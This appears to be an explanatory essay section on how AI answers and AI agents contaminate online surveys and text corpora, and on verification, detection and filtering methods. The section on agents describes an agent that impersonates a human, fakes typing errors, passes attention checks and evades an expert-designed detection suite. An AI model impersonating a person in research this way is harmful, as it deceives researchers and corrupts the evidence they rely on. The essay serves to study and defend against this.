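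More recent results depend heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports on a short survey about drones and privacy, run on two platforms in summer 2025. The researchers flagged participants who copied questions out and pasted text in, pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants (4 of 50) on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 84% on MTurk. Nobody knows how many of those flagged really used AI.

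The survey also asked people whom they would choose to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants flagged across the main conditions, 16 chose a scientist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only 1 of the other 153 did, and those participants most often named a relative or friend. Flagged participants were also more comfortable with a drone filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms, so a researcher who relied on them might underestimate how much people care about privacy.

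AI may not be the whole explanation. Xu and Malkin report that 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from MTurk and 145 of the other 153 from Prolific, so comparing these groups is almost the same as comparing the two platforms. Some MTurk participants may have clicked at random. When the researchers disabled copy and paste for another MTurk group, 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data, so blocking the tool does not guarantee considered answers.

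### Agents that answer whole surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that can operate a web browser and complete a survey by itself. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It kept to an invented identity and typed letter by letter, with plausible mistakes. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent always typed 17.

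Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than joining a survey panel, building a credible history there and going unnoticed. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and two of them have worked for or advised Prolific. Their objection is still sound, because an agent built in a laboratory cannot show how many agents are answering real surveys.

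*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested for AI agents on seven platforms. It used five tests, including typing patterns, invisible instructions that only a program would read, and questions that AI can answer but hardly any person can. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, which is not clearly different from the in-person rate, 41% on MTurk, and between 9% and 20% on the other five platforms. Some of the online failures may be people who looked up or pasted answers, which would have been hard to do in front of a research assistant. The tests may also miss people who used AI to improve their own answers.

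A Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), found less contamination. Prolific's own detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company. The studies used different tests, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both found large differences between suppliers.

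Zhang and colleagues also had an expert with full knowledge of their tests design an agent, and the tests never detected the final version. That version took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Some of the protection is therefore economic and would weaken if agents became cheaper.

AI answers can distort even surveys about whether people accept AI. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among in-person participants. Without the responses that failed the tests, the MTurk average dropped to 1.22, no longer clearly different from the in-person average. People who use AI for surveys probably also find it more acceptable, so some of the high ratings may have been sincere. In a commentary on the study, *From authenticity ecosystems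 to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that an agent can write fluently about shampoo but has never used it. For the same reason, an agent's opinion of a cultural change is no evidence of what it is like to live with that change.

### People who do not use chatbots

People who don't use chatbots are an imperfect control group, because many are still exposed to AI's writing. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they did not use chatbots. But 60% of all adults read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. That leaves 40% who either didn't read the summaries or weren't sure. Even if none of that 40% used chatbots, at least 11% of adults must read the summaries without using chatbots, which is more than a fifth of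 non-users. Non-users also read web pages that AI wrote and talk to people who use chatbots.

Non-users are also unrepresentative of the population. About three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with four in ten or fewer of those under 50. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. The group is also shrinking. It made up 66% of adults in 2024, though the survey question was slightly different then, and about a fifth of the remaining non-users think they are at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If younger people leave the group first, its average language will sound older even though no individual member's language has changed.

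Researchers can avoid this last problem by following the same people over time, but the comparison can still mismeasure AI's effect on users because AI can also change how non-users write. Suppose a word would have stayed at 10 uses per million words without AI. If it rises to 16 among chatbot users and to 12 among non-users, who picked it up from the users, AI's effect on users is 6, but the difference between the groups is only 4. If non-users instead drop to 8 because they avoid the word for sounding like AI, the difference is 8, which overstates the effect. Non-users can help show that AI had an effect, but not exactly how large it was.

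Non-users are no better able than users to judge whether a change is welcome. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users, yet 48% of them expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Using a chatbot evidently does not make people approve of AI, so a fair panel needs both users and non-users.

### What verification can prove

Researchers could collect new work under supervision or rely on technical records of where a file came from, though the two methods certify different things. The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera or editing program attach a digitally signed record of a file's origin and edits.

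| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised writing | This person wrote the text without AI help during the session | Whether they prepared with a chatbot or learned its habits earlier |
| Live recorded speech | This person spoke these words | Whether AI wrote a script they had memorised |
| Trusted timestamp | This file existed by a certain date and has not changed since | Who or what made it |
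| C2PA record | Who signed the record, and that nobody has altered the signed content since | Whether the signer's account is true and complete |

A camera can attach a signed provenance record to a photograph of a screen showing an AI picture. Many programs and websites also remove these records, so a file without one may still be human work. A timestamp can rule out only models released after it, so one from October 2022 rules out ChatGPT. Timestamping new work today can't rule out current models, but it would let researchers in 2036 use that work as a baseline for changes after 2026.

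None of these methods shows that the author is independent of AI. Someone who has spent a year polishing emails with ChatGPT could write in its style in an exam hall, and the certificate of human authorship would still be correct. The podcast speakers who picked up "delve" are a likely real case. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) includes such carry-over in "LLM spillover", along with changes in behaviour when people suspect that another participant is a machine. Strict checks may increase that suspicion and so alter the behaviour that researchers want to record.

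Recording how much each contributor uses AI would help researchers compare heavy and light users, although the comparison would rely on what contributors report.

Rilla and colleagues consider live sessions, in which participants answer aloud, the most reliable form of verification but also the most demanding for staff. If people wrote 500 words an hour under supervision and earned $15 an hour, the rate that Xu and Malkin paid, a million words would cost $30,000, not counting the supervisors. If a word has gone from 10 to 20 uses per million since 2021, a sample this size would contain it about 20 times, and an equally large archive sample would contain it about 10 times. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifteen. Ten million words would give a much clearer answer for $300,000, but a trillion words for pretraining would cost $30 billion.

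Speech is quicker to collect, because people speaking at 150 words a minute produce a million words in about 111 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for writing. Real samples of either would have to be larger than this calculation suggests, because one person may use the same word many times.

### Filtering recent text

Developers who need billions of recent words have to take them from sources that also contain AI writing, then try to filter out the AI text with detectors or watermark tests.

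Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose screening large batches of text instead of single pages. They measure the variety of words, how steeply phrase frequencies fall from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. AI text tends to produce less disagreement. They compare each batch with a sample from before generative AI was widespread. If the three measures were unrelated, the score would be

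$$s = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + z_3^2},$$

where each $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the batch and the old sample. A batch that is 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations away scores 3. The full formula also allows for correlations between the measures. Squaring removes the direction of each difference, so a batch of dialect poetry with an unusually rich vocabulary could score as high as a batch of dull machine text.

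The evidence for the method is thin so far. In one test, the score ranked 36 small collections by their share of synthetic text with a correlation of 0.93, but word variety alone did better, at 0.97. The synthetic text was easy to spot because it consisted of repetitive sentences the researchers had written themselves. A second test used output from four small language models. When the score was used to tell a generated document from a human one, it was right 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, but the test included only 12 documents of each kind.

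Myakala and colleagues also checked how often the score wrongly flags clean text. With their first method of setting the threshold, the score flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical text, when the target was 5%. A better method kept the rate between 4% and 7% in every field. But much of the "human" text in this check, except for the computer code, came from templates, so the result may not hold for real documents.

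They warn that the method could wrongly remove writing by non-native speakers and text in plain language, but they did not test this. Such errors could change the makeup of a collection. Visokay and colleagues measured error rates of 4.5% for English pages and 28.5% for pages mixing English with another language. If a filter with these error rates were applied to a million human-written pages, 20,000 of them mixed, it would delete 5,700 of the mixed pages and reduce their share of the collection from 2% to 1.5%. The overall error rate would be only 5%, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the loss.

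Filters for AI text can also make AI's influence on people look smaller than it is. For example, if 90% of writers still use a word 10 times per million words, and the other 10% use it 40 times after a year with a chatbot, the true average is 13. If a detector mistakes half of the second group's writing for AI text and that half is removed, the average drops to 11.6, and about half of the rise is lost.

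A watermark test largely avoids this error because people who pick up words common in AI text do not reproduce the watermark's hidden pattern. But it can detect text only from models whose developers add a watermark, and rewording weakens the signal. If watermarked models write 60% of AI text and the watermark survives editing in 70% of that, the test finds 42% of AI text. If a third of web pages contained AI text, removing the pages the test finds would lower that share only to about 22%.

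Strict filtering can also remove information worth keeping. In a small experiment, Myakala and colleagues mixed eight invented facts into text that was mostly synthetic. Removing the 60% of batches with the highest scores neither helped nor hurt. Removing 75% deleted some of the facts, and the model trained on the remaining text could recall only five or six of the eight.

### Places with less AI text

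Developers could instead collect text that AI has influenced less, such as .edu and .gov pages, which had the lowest AI shares in the count by Bestvater and colleagues. These pages could help measure change in official and academic English. But they contain little from teenagers, casual writers or people who write in dialect, and the two domains belong almost entirely to American institutions. The people who write them may also pick up AI phrasing elsewhere.

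In languages that people mostly speak and seldom write online, models have little text to learn from and probably produce little. Recordings of everyday conversation in such a language could preserve words and stories that no web archive contains. If the speakers agreed to this use, the recordings would be excellent material for keeping a model of that language close to human usage. But they leave out the larger languages in which AI is used most, so they cannot show how English would have developed without ChatGPT.

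Their speakers may not be isolated from AI either. Many use a second language at school, at work or on their phones, and phrases from a chatbot in that language can pass into their first language. If researchers recorded only elders who speak no other language, they would miss how most younger people talk. They would also repeat the mistake of the collectors who treated signs of contact as spoiling a culture.

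### Which source for which job

The ranking below includes dated archives, because none of the newer sources replaces them.

| Job | Best source | Next best | Poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring a model | Dated archives | Filtered recent text | New supervised work, which is too scarce |
| Measuring change | Dated archives compared with new supervised work from similar people | Non-users followed over time | Filtered recent text |
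| Judging change | A random sample of verified people, including chatbot users | Volunteers from a platform with few AI answers | Non-users alone |

The ranking for anchoring is fairly secure because it depends mostly on quantity. Archives are large and contain no text from models released after they were collected. Filtered recent text adds current facts and usage, but nobody has shown how much human writing from each group the filters remove. Tuning is an exception because it may need only a few thousand examples, which people could write under supervision. A language that is rarely written may have hardly any archive, so new recordings may be the best source for it.

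The ranking for measuring change is less certain. Comparing an archive with a new supervised sample can show that language has changed, but not how much of the change AI caused. People who don't use AI can help separate its effect from other changes, if they resemble the users and haven't picked up too much of their language. A researcher who studies only official prose might do better to follow the same government websites over time, as long as AI use remains rare there.

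The hardest decision is who should judge cultural change. A random sample represents the public better than volunteers do, and interviewing people face to face can exclude AI agents. But no check can exclude tastes that people have already acquired from AI, and nobody has measured how far those tastes have moved. Starting now, researchers could ask the same people the same questions every few years and keep the dated answers. This would show how much people's judgments had changed, but not whether the earlier or later ones deserved more weight.
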